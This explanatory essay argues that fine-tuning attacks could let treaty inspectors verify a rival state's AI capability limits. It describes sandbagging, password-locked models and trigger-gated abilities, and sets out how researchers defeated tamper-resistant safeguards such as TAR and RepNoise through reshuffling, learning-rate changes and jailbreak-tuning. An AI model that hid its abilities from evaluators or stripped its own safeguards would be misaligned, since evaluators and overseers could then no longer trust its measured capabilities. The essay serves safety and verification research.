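# Why the success of fine-tuning attacks helps verify a rival's AI capabilities

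## Background: testing a rival's model by fine-tuning it

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to adapt a model to a particular job. Others use it to remove a developer's built-in protections, and because they usually succeed, AI safety researchers tend to consider it a threat. An inspector could use the same technique to find out what a foreign model can really do, and would benefit from its high success rate.

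Suppose two rival states agree that no AI model may exceed a set level of skill at some dangerous task, such as breaking into the software that runs a power grid. One of them, the inspected state, submits a model. The other sends inspectors, who may prompt and fine-tune the model inside a secured facility that keeps them from taking a copy home. The inspectors then report whether the model is within the limit. This arrangement is hypothetical, but its parts appear in published proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a cap on a model's score in a risk test as one example of a rule that states might want to check. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) 2026 summary of verification mechanisms considers having states evaluate each other's models.

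### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine its output for a given input. The largest models have more than a trillion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further, even without the developer's consent. A developer who keeps the weights private can screen requests, monitor for abuse and block users. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and change, cannot do any of this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

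Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in many small steps. In the most common form, the trainer supplies a question with a good answer (a demonstration), measures how far the model's prediction is from that answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The trainer repeats this for the whole set of examples. When good answers are hard to get, the trainer can instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and the trainer scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An inspector can therefore fine-tune a model without demonstrations, provided that someone or something can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

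Full-parameter fine-tuning changes every weight. It is expensive, because the computer has to store several extra numbers for each weight while training runs. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article by an AI company, puts the usual requirement at roughly ten times as many chips as it takes simply to run the model. The cheaper kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small add-on beside them. A model keeps most of its weights in large rectangular tables, or matrices, and for such a matrix W the method substitutes

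W′ = W + γBA,

where B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a fixed scaling number. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. Give B 16 columns and A 16 rows, and the two together hold about 131,000, which are the only ones that training touches. On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues could cut the number of trained values by a factor of 10,000.

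This saving usually comes with little loss in performance. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full-parameter fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but falls behind when the data contains more information than the add-on can store. An inspector with a modest number of chips could therefore train many add-ons on one copy of the submitted model and reserve full-parameter fine-tuning for the few attempts that need a lot of data.

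A safeguard is a measure intended to prevent a model from causing harm. Some safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions, sit outside the weights and no longer apply when someone else runs the weights on another machine. Others change the weights themselves. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge while leaving the rest intact. A fine-tuning attack is fine-tuning meant to bring out behaviour or ability that the model's maker suppressed. Developers have responded with tamper-resistant safeguards, which they build to survive changes to the weights, especially fine-tuning.

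### Elicitation and sandbagging

Evaluators use the word elicitation for any procedure that gets a model to show the best it can do on a task, such as rewording the prompt, giving the model tools or more time, or fine-tuning it. They already use fine-tuning for this purpose. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to elicit at least as well as a likely misuser could, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists fine-tuning among the code's example measures. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it, making it as capable as it could in biology and hacking to estimate the worst that a stranger might do with it.

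OpenAI had good reason to want that test to succeed, but an inspected state with something to hide would not. Its model might sandbag, which means performing below its true ability on a test, whether the model or its developer is the cause. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A capable model might hide its abilities on its own initiative, a developer might try to remove a dangerous ability with shallow unlearning and mistakenly leave it in place, or someone might deliberately train the model to defeat the evaluation. Deliberate training is the main worry in an inspection between rivals. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) compares a developer who does this to Volkswagen, which hid how much its cars polluted.

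Taylor and colleagues also distinguish elicitation, which means recovering a model's true capability level whatever the cause of its underperformance, from detection, which means establishing that a model was sandbagging without falsely flagging an honest one. Verifying a capability limit mostly requires elicitation, because the state is in breach if its model can exceed the agreed level, and the inspector need not prove that anyone meant to hide it.

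### Why a test gives a lower bound and a limit needs an upper bound

An inspector who sees a model complete a task knows that it can do the task, but a failure shows only that the model failed under those conditions. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on ability (the model can do at least this much) but not an upper bound (it can do no more than this). One of their examples is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt.

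If s(m, e) is the score that model m reaches under elicitation procedure e, then the model's ability is the highest value of s(m, e) across all the procedures its owner could reasonably apply. Each test measures the score for one e, so the model's ability is at least that score and may be far higher. An agreement that sets a limit L applies to the maximum, so one score above L is enough to prove a breach, but compliance would remain unproven even after a hundred lower scores.

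Developers can accept a lower bound because they can at least use it to identify abilities their protections have to cover. It is much less useful to a state that is holding back its own models on condition that its rival does the same.

Careful questioning will not close the gap either. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, says the lower-bound problem is well known in the field and proves a result about the extreme case. If a model can tell apart every pair of inputs that a weaker model tells apart, it can in principle give exactly the weaker model's replies. No examiner who sees only the replies could then distinguish the two models, however hard the questions. The theorem leaves open whether anyone could build such an imitator. It also concerns a model whose weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which in Mahran's terms produces a different agent, and the owner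 had no chance to prepare that agent's answers.

This is the reason to let inspectors train the model as well as question it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should attack a model's weights even when ordinary users will only ever send it text. They borrow this principle from safety engineering, where builders test a structure under heavier loads than they expect it to carry.

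Fine-tuning still does not give a strict upper bound on a model's abilities, because an untried dataset or method might have brought out more. But it can change how much an inspector learns from a null result, in which fine-tuning brings out no ability above the agreed limit. The recovery rate is the probability that the inspector's fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability if one exists. At a recovery rate of 50%, the inspection would miss half of all hidden abilities and a null result would offer little reassurance, whereas at 99% it would miss one in a hundred.

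Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction, by teaching the model something it could not do before. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes already reachable behaviour more likely from training that enlarges the set of behaviours the model can reach. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formally defines the same distinction. An inspector with enough data on the dangerous task could train the ability into a model that lacked it and then announce a breach, so the two states' agreement has to specify how much training a fair test allows.

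### Absent, suppressed and locked abilities

If the agreed limit is 50 correct answers out of 100 and the submitted model gets 20, that score could have three different causes.

The model may lack the ability, perhaps because it is too small or because its developer kept the relevant material out of the training data. In that case, no prompt will help, and a short round of fine-tuning will not help much, because the inspector would have to teach the task more or less from the beginning.

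Alternatively, the ability may be suppressed, meaning that it is in the weights but later training stops it from showing for any user, including the owner. Refusal training is visible to an inspector, who can see the model declining to answer. Unlearning is harder to detect because the model may give wrong answers, just as a model that never learned the material would, even if most of the knowledge is still there. Suppression need not involve bad faith, since a state might submit a model with its ordinary commercial safeguards still in place.

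Finally, the ability may be locked behind a trigger that only the owner knows. The standard laboratory version is the password-locked model, which performs poorly unless its input contains a password. Greenblatt and colleagues trained theirs on two sets of examples. One paired ordinary questions with a much weaker model's answers. The other put the password before and after each question and supplied a strong model's answers. Without the password, the trained model answers like the weak one. Researchers can confirm that the ability is there by typing in the password, but an inspector who doesn't know it can't.

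A suppressed or locked ability should count against the limit just as an open one does, because the inspected state holds the weights and can recover the ability whenever it likes. It can undo its own safeguards with the same fine-tuning that someone misusing the model would try, and it can open a lock by typing the trigger. The agreement therefore has to define ability more broadly than research commonly does. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the skill (asking for a translation is fine, pasting in a French dictionary is not). They note that this definition leaves out abilities that only fine-tuning would recover.

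### Who attacks and who defends

Most research on fine-tuning attacks concerns models whose weights are publicly released. In that setting, the person fine-tuning the model might misuse it, and everyone else is safer if the developer's safeguard holds. In an inspection, the person fine-tuning the model is an inspector, and the developer whose safeguard is under attack is the rival.

| Setting | Who attacks | Who defends | Whose success serves safety |
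|---|---|---|---|
| Public release of weights | Misuser | Developer | The defender's |
| Inspection under an agreement | Inspector | Inspected state | The attacker's |

The inspected state is a defender only if it is cheating. A state that has stayed within the limit has no hidden capability to protect, and it benefits from a thorough inspection because a cursory one could not show that it complied.

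There are three competing views of what follows from this reversal. The first is that fine-tuning attacks succeed regularly enough that an inspector could expect to bring out a hidden ability, so states can check a limit on capabilities. The second is that those attacks succeeded against developers who were not trying to deceive an inspector, so they are a poor guide to a state that hides an ability on purpose and keeps its method secret. The third is that attackers are ahead only for now, and better tamper-resistant safeguards will end the advantage the inspector depends on.

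## The first view: an attacker's advantage makes a capability limit checkable

The case for checking a capability limit by fine-tuning has four steps:

1. Fine-tuning usually recovers abilities that a developer has suppressed or locked.
2. An inspector who has access to the weights can fine-tune the model.
3. So if serious fine-tuning brings out no ability above the agreed limit, the model probably has no such ability.
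4. So a null result supports an upper bound on what the model can do.

The conclusion is only probabilistic, but states have accepted less than certainty before. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), US Secretary of State George Shultz testified in 1988 that absolute verification does not exist, but that the provisions of a missile treaty with the Soviet Union were good enough.

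No published treaty proposal appears to make the whole argument. Baker and colleagues hold that much of the verification problem is identifying which models, data and code a state used, so that inspectors can run whatever tests they want. Much of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is about whether a data centre is using its chips for a large training run. The four steps come instead from research on evaluating and attacking models, and the account of when they would deter cheating comes from the theory of arms inspections.

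OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are a practical example, though not from a treaty. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars by fine-tuning the model with OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3, one of the company's closed models, by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk, so it treated the attack's limited success as evidence of a limit on gpt-oss's capabilities. The result contributed to its decision to publish the weights. Unlike OpenAI, which had trained gpt-oss itself, an inspector would not know how a rival had trained its model.

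### How fine-tuning brings an ability back

Researchers have often recovered suppressed abilities with very little training. Che and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods within 16 training steps, and Taylor and colleagues restored the full performance of their sandbagging models with one correct demonstration. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activity instead of training it. In eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked and the honest score, about as much as fine-tuning does. An inspector could use a method like this to check the results of fine-tuning.

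*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains why so little training might be enough. A model that sandbags follows a simple rule, roughly "do badly on this kind of task". If the training examples include that kind of task, following the rule makes the model's predictions worse. Training can then reduce the error by weakening the rule, without teaching the model the task itself. Refusals disappear after a few examples for the same reason.

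The explanation also indicates that an inspector's training examples must resemble the tasks on which the model is holding back. Taylor and colleagues found that demonstrations of other tasks, on which their models were not sandbagging, failed to remove the sandbagging. An inspector checking a limit on attacks against power grids would therefore need realistic problems involving such attacks, because general programming exercises might have no effect.

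The demonstrations also have to be good enough. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) requires them to come from a source at least as capable as the model would be if it stopped sandbagging, and to suit the way the model works best. Its example is a model much better at solving problems by computation than by analysis. If the evaluator trains it only on analytical solutions, it will compute less often, and the fine-tuning will not bring out its full ability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which concerns hacking ability, adds that training may fail to carry over to problems the model has not seen, so it recommends conservative thresholds. In a treaty, that would mean setting the limit some way below the level of ability the states fear.

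Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it gives the model another way to hold back. If the model never attempts a winning strategy, the scorer has nothing to reward. Redwood Research suggests countering this by telling the model which strategies to try and checking that it tries them. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) reports no evidence that a model can keep sandbagging through supervised fine-tuning on a task, but it treats the claim that current models cannot do so as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

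Che and colleagues also provide some direct evidence that fine-tuning can set an upper limit on what other methods would find. They compared two fine-tuning attacks with five methods that search for an effective prompt, using 65 models that had undergone unlearning. On 64 of the models, the better fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much as the best prompt. When they added attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private, fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60 of the 65. An evaluator who relied on fine-tuning would therefore seldom have underestimated what an unfamiliar prompt could achieve on these models. But the five exceptions rule out a guarantee, and all 65 models derived from one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

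### Why the inspector has the easier task

Experiments show only that attackers have won so far. Supporters of the first view can also give reasons to expect attackers to keep winning, starting with the order in which the two sides move.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes this order for models with public weights. The defender chooses a defence, builds it into the weights and releases them. The attacker then examines the weights and chooses the data, the training method and how long to train. The defender could train the defence for longer, but the attacker can then train for even longer. An inspected state is in the defender's position once it has handed over its model.

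Game theory has a general result about this. Let S(D, A) be the probability that attack A recovers an ability protected by defence D. The defender wants S to be low and the attacker wants it to be high. Whatever defences and attacks are available,

min over D of [max over A of S(D, A)] ≥ max over A of [min over D of S(D, A)].

The left side is the attacker's chance of success when the defender chooses first, and the right side is the chance when the attacker chooses first. Going second therefore never hurts the attacker, although the two sides might be equal. The left side also assumes that the attacker knows which defence it faces. An inspector sees the weights but may not be able to tell from them how the owner hid an ability, and so gets only part of the benefit. Repeated attempts can make up some of the difference, because the inspector can reload the original weights after each failure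 and try something else, while the owner cannot repair the defence between attempts.

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences whose designers had planned for a limited attacker, such as one who trains for only a few steps. Nothing enforces the protection once an attacker goes beyond that limit. The researchers continued training defended models in 72 runs, and every model ended up more harmful than it was at release. They measured willingness to give harmful answers, so the result bears more directly on refusal training than on a deliberately locked skill.

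The inspector can also afford more than most attackers in the published research. A forum comment titled *What attack budget are you imagining defending against?* calls one pass through 10,000 examples a tiny budget compared with the cost of training the model. The commenter suggests planning for an attacker such as China to spend 1% to 10% of that training cost, and sees no promising way to make fine-tuning hard for anyone with that budget. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, that would be $10 million to $100 million. This is one person's judgement, but a state that has signed a treaty to limit dangerous AI could plausibly pay that much.

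An inspector also needs to achieve less than a misuser, because the inspector needs only a high score on the forbidden task and can ignore damage to the model's other abilities. A misuser needs the stripped model to remain generally competent, and some defences exploit this by making the whole model deteriorate under harmful training.

A state that wants to use a dangerous model after an inspection can't hide the model's ability too thoroughly, because it must be able to restore that ability easily. Destroying the ability would leave inspectors nothing to find, but the state would then have complied with the agreement. A cheating state therefore has to leave the ability largely intact in the weights and hold it back with something comparatively small. The locks that Le and colleagues studied fit this description. Each kept the model's accuracy low until one internal quantity crossed a threshold.

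This reasoning has a gap, because an ability that the owner can easily restore with a password may still be hard for anyone else to restore. The first view holds only if fine-tuning can bypass the lock without the password.

An inspector's confidence has to come from the ease of the attack, because the inspector cannot count on having better access than the owner. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can be more confident of finding what a misuser would find if they have something the misuser lacks, such as the ability to fine-tune. They add that this advantage disappears once an attacker has the weights. An inspected state has the weights from the start, along with the training data and any trigger it has installed.

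### How much a null result should reassure

If the test finds no hidden ability, the inspector needs to know the chance that one exists anyway. This depends on the recovery rate and on how likely cheating was before the test.

Let h be the probability, before the inspection, that the model hides an ability above the limit, and let r be the recovery rate. Assume that there are no false alarms, so fine-tuning never pushes a compliant model over the limit. A null result can then come from a cheating state whose model the inspector failed to unlock, with probability h(1 − r), or from a compliant state, with probability 1 − h. The chance that an ability remains hidden is the first of these as a share of the total:

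P(hidden | null result) = h(1 − r) / (h(1 − r) + 1 − h).

Suppose h is 30% and there are 1,000 inspections. In 300 of them, the model hides an ability. At a recovery rate of 95%, inspectors find 285 of these and miss 15. The 700 compliant models also give null results, so 15 of the 715 null results are wrong, or about 2%. At a recovery rate of 50%, inspectors miss 150, so about 18% of the 850 null results are wrong.

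The same calculation for other starting suspicions gives these chances that an ability remains hidden after a null result:

| Suspicion before the inspection (h) | r = 50% | r = 80% | r = 95% | r = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 18% | 8% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 54% | 32% | 10% | 2% |

A state that deeply distrusts its rival needs a much better inspection to reach the same confidence as a more trusting one. Two governments could accept the same recovery rate of 95%, yet after the same null result one could put the remaining risk below 1% and the other at 10%.

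Inspectors can raise the recovery rate by using several methods. If two methods each recover 80% of hidden abilities and their failures are unrelated, together they miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. The failures are probably related, though. Che and colleagues measured how well eleven attacks worked on their 65 models and found that three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation. This suggests that different attacks exploit similar weaknesses. If so, a model that withstands one attack is more likely to withstand the next, and an inspector would gain more from adding a different kind of attack than from adding another version of one already used.

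### When hiding an ability does not pay

An inspection that leaves some doubt can still prevent cheating, because a state has to decide whether to cheat before it knows what the inspection will find. *Verification for International AI Governance* uses the term "covert adversary" for a party that cheats whenever it can get away with it. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), a paper on the mathematics of inspections, notes that people generally regard deterrence as the main aim of verification.

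Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple model of the state's choice. Complying is worth 0 to the state. Undetected cheating brings a gain G, and detected cheating brings a penalty P. If the inspector recovers a hidden ability with probability r, then hiding one is worth on average

(1 − r)G − rP.

This is negative, so complying is the better choice, whenever r is greater than G/(G + P). If the gain is 1 and the penalty is 4, the threshold is 1/5, so a recovery rate above 20% deters cheating. At 50%, a cheating state would expect to lose 1.5. In the earlier example, a 50% recovery rate still left an 18% chance of a hidden ability, so deterring cheating can be much easier than ruling it out.

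The threshold rises quickly with the stakes. If a secret model would give a decisive military advantage worth 20, and the penalty remained 4, the inspector would need a recovery rate above 83%. A powerful state might also doubt that anyone would impose the penalty, which has the same effect as lowering P.

Deterrence depends on the state's estimate of the recovery rate, r, while the value of a null result depends on the inspector's estimate. The two may differ because only the state knows how it would hide an ability, and this is the basis of the second view's objection. If the state believes that r is high, it has less reason to cheat, which lowers h and makes a null result more reassuring.

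False alarms weaken the incentive to comply, because an honest state then faces some risk of an accusation. The likely cause here is fine-tuning that teaches the model the forbidden ability. If this happens to a compliant state with probability α and costs it F, Avenhaus's model raises the threshold to

r > (G + αF) / (G + P).

With a 10% probability of a false alarm and a loss of 2 if one occurs, the threshold in the first example rises from 20% to 24%. More training may increase both r and α, so an inspector cannot simply train for as long as the budget allows.

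False alarms can also make the inspector less willing to inspect. An inspector who is sure that the state complies knows that an inspection could only produce a false alarm, and is tempted to skip it. A state that expects the inspector to skip it is then tempted to cheat. Avenhaus shows that compliance can be stable again if the inspector always inspects and credibly announces the false-alarm rate in advance. States could write the commitment to inspect and the false-alarm rate into the agreement and still let inspectors choose their training data and methods after receiving the weights.

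### Bounding an ability without proving deceit

An inspector who does not have to prove intent does not have to explain a low score either. Suppose again that the limit is 50 correct answers out of 100, and that fine-tuning raises the submitted model's score from 20 to 35. The owner may have suppressed some of the model's ability, or the model may have learned from the inspector's examples. The inspector would have to decide between these explanations to prove deceit, but can report that the model stayed below 50 without doing so. The cause matters only if the score passes 50, and then the question is whether the inspector stayed within the amount of training that the agreement allows.

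In an auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, training was an unreliable way to identify sandbagging models, but it could restore their full performance. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and another team had to identify which two. The second team classified one of the five models correctly without training and two correctly with it. Yet fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, although for one of them the researchers established this only after the game, because the team had run out of time. Some of the models that were not sandbagging also improved after a demonstration, so a rise in score was weak evidence of sandbagging. The training would still have given an inspector the scores needed to apply a limit.

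An agreement can lose this advantage if it makes the penalty depend on intent. Suppose the recovery rate is 95%, the gain is 1 and the penalty is 4, but inspectors can prove deliberate hiding in only one in five of the cases where they recover an ability. If the state keeps its model whenever they can't prove it, the state is penalized 19% of the time and enjoys the gain 81% of the time. Hiding then has an expected value of 0.05, even though the inspectors almost always find the ability.

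Penalising a state whenever its model exceeds the limit, whatever the reason, would restore the incentive to comply. The penalty would also apply to a state that had tried to remove an ability through unlearning and wrongly believed it had succeeded. States would therefore have good reason to test their own models by fine-tuning them before submitting them.

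## The record of broken safeguards, 2024 to 2026

The first view depends on a high recovery rate, and most of the public evidence for a high rate comes from attacks on defended open-weight models. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers broke almost every defence they tested on these models. But they measured success in two ways, and only one is directly relevant to a capability limit.

Some experiments measure compliance, meaning how readily a model answers harmful requests. A judge, usually another language model, scores the answers. Other experiments measure knowledge, usually with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that serve as a proxy for expertise useful in making weapons. Random guessing scores about 25%, so a successful unlearning method should lower a model's score to roughly that level.

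A model that no longer refuses requests may still know nothing dangerous, so restoring compliance only removes an obstacle for an inspector. Restoring knowledge gives some indication of what the model can do. If the agreement limits a skill, even a WMDP score is indirect evidence, since a model might pass an exam on hacking and still be unable to break into a computer system.

### TAR and RepNoise

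Two defences from 2024 became the first test cases. One of them, RepNoise, is meant to stop a model from complying with harmful requests. Its developers trained a model until its internal activity on harmful questions resembled random noise at every layer, hoping that an attacker's fine-tuning would have nothing to build on. They reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

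The other defence, Tampering Attack Resistance or TAR, aims mainly at knowledge. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first applied an ordinary unlearning method and then trained the model against simulated attacks. In each of 750 rounds, they fine-tuned the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, measured how it behaved afterwards, and adjusted the weights from before the attack so that a similar attack would achieve less. In symbols, they looked for weights θ that minimise

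λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

attack(θ) denotes the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks in the training set. L_TR is low when the attacked model still fails on hazardous text, L_retain is low when the model keeps its other abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues used it to maximize the attacker's prediction error, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell again. They got better results by training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word, which kept the error high throughout the simulated attack.

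Tamirisa and colleagues then ran 28 fine-tuning attacks, some lasting 5,000 steps, on a version of Llama-3-8B defended with TAR. The undefended model scored 70.5% on the biology questions. The TAR model scored 24.0% before the attacks and 31.3% on average after them, while models defended with four other methods averaged between 57% and 60% after attack. TAR also lowered the model's score on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.9%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR did not withstand the two attacks that used LoRA-style fine-tuning, but they expected later work to fix this easily.

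In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked the released versions of both models, using only the kinds of attack that the developers had set out to resist. RepNoise's original code always presented the training examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues' first change was to shuffle the examples, and they then ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights), the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

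Shuffling defeated TAR as well. Its developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third brought the biology score back to only about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, and each brought the score above 60% at least once. In an MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) likewise reports that the same attack on TAR could succeed from some starting conditions and fail from others.

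A defence that fails only sometimes gives little protection against an inspector who can reload the weights and try again. If an attack works on one run in five, ten independent runs will include at least one success about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Reshuffling makes the runs independent, but switching between related attack methods does not. Reshuffling cannot help if the attack has no chance of working on that model.

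Qi and colleagues also replaced the developers' own training software with a widely used standard program, which made the attacks more reliable against both defences. They based a third change on how TAR worked. In the first few steps of an attack, the weight updates were so large that they wrecked the model. Qi and colleagues therefore started with a very small step size, raised it gradually over the first 100 steps instead of the first 30, and then reduced it again. This largely removed the early disruption, and the attack then consistently recovered most of the lost score. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their loss function to avoid a defence that worked only at the start of an attack, but the finished model still depended heavily on those first steps.

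One early version of TAR could be bypassed without fine-tuning. It scored about 25% when Qi and colleagues gave it the bare test questions, but more than 45% when they put the questions in the underlying model's chat format and had people or GPT-4o identify the option chosen in its written answers. A second version fixed this weakness, but it often gave nonsensical replies to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also scored only 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model.

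The most useful of these experiments for verification are those in which Qi and colleagues left the forbidden material out of the training data. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. Training the TAR model on text its developers had selected as safe to retain largely restored its score on the biology questions. If the knowledge were gone, this training should not have brought it back.

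An inspector could use the same method to reduce false alarms. If a model's score on a dangerous subject rises after training on data that contain nothing about that subject, the inspector cannot have taught the subject to the model. A score that does not rise doesn't rule out the ability, which might stay hidden until the training data include the relevant task.

Qi and colleagues also objected to averaging the results of TAR's 28 attacks. In the biology tests, 20 of them were variations of one approach on the same dataset, and only two used LoRA, so the attacks that worked best had little effect on the average. An inspector applying a capability limit would instead need the highest score from any attack.

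### How much knowledge comes back

In 2025, Che and colleagues extended the comparison to eight unlearning methods. They applied each to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions per method from different points in training, and added the released TAR model, for a total of 65 models. Their fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. When they attacked the best version from each method, a single step of full-parameter fine-tuning raised the biology score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight.

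Fine-tuning matched or beat the prompt-based attacks on nearly all of these models, but it could still have missed some of the removed capability. These experiments allow a direct check, because the researchers knew that the original model scored 0.70. The table shows the best version from each unlearning method, with the highest score from any of six attacks on its weights or internal activity. The last column gives the share of the lost score that the attack recovered.

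| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Best score after attack | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.71 | All |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.67 | 93% |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.66 | 91% |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.65 | 88% |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.64 | 85% |
| RMU + LAT | 0.32 | 0.64 | 84% |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.57 | 70% |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.36 | 19% |

Suppose an agreement set the limit at 0.60. The original model would be in breach, but an inspector who relied on these brief attacks would get 0.57 from the RMU version and pass it. The TAR version would pass easily. Inspectors would not have the original model's score, which would show that something was missing.

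Che and colleagues gave TAR little credit for its resistance because the model could hardly produce fluent text. It scored 0.12 on a test of conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original model. That is a good reason for a company not to use TAR in a product, but a state might still submit a barely usable model for inspection if it knew how to repair the model later.

More persistent attacks recover much more from the same defence. Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR lasted 1,000 steps, and the successful ones took it above 0.60. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that a better choice of learning rate could reach that level much faster. To compare their own new defence, SpecDef, with earlier ones, they attacked nine methods that developers apply after a model's main training, including RepNoise, which Rosati had helped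 to create. They fine-tuned each model at five learning rates and recorded how many steps it took to pass 60% on the biology questions.

TAR looked excellent at the lowest learning rate, 10⁻⁶, where its score was still 0.31 after 510 steps. At five times that rate, its score passed 60% after an average of 126 steps, and at ten times, after 66. At the highest rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵, all nine methods failed after an average of 66 steps or fewer. Testing only the lowest rate would have suggested that most of these defences worked.

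The same training also raised the score of an undefended Llama-3.1-8B from 0.48 to above 0.60, so some of the improvement in the defended models may be new learning, or practice with the kind of question in the test, rather than recovery. If the limit were 0.55, the attack would push a compliant model over it. An inspector could guard against this by running the same training on a comparable model with no safeguard and measuring how much it improves.

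All these knowledge tests used models with about 8 billion weights, a small fraction of the size of the largest models, and covered knowledge that a developer had tried to remove by a published method. In these tests, 16 steps of training usually recovered most of the missing score. At every learning rate but the lowest, an average of 126 steps or fewer was enough to bring even TAR above 60%. An inspector's recovery rate would depend heavily on whether the agreement let the inspector search for a suitable learning rate.

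### Restoring compliance

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest tests of compliance in *TamperBench*, using nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

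All 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack, and the ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training examples with the kind of prompt people use to get around refusals, produced the highest score on 14 of the 21. Plain fine-tuning was almost as effective. Size alone gave no protection. In a smaller experiment, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 64 harmful examples and it scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

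When Hossain and colleagues dropped the requirement to preserve general ability and searched only for harmfulness, full-parameter fine-tuning cut the MMLU-Pro score of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 59% to 18%. The model would then attempt almost anything, but it had lost much of its ability to do it well. An inspector who judged an attack by whether the model stopped refusing might damage the ability the inspection was meant to measure.

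Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Because some designers had planned for weaker attackers, the researchers also tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against an attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. This helped on some models. With Booster, for example, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the weaker attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. But a full-strength LoRA attack still left harmfulness at 0.82 or higher on every model with either tuned defence.

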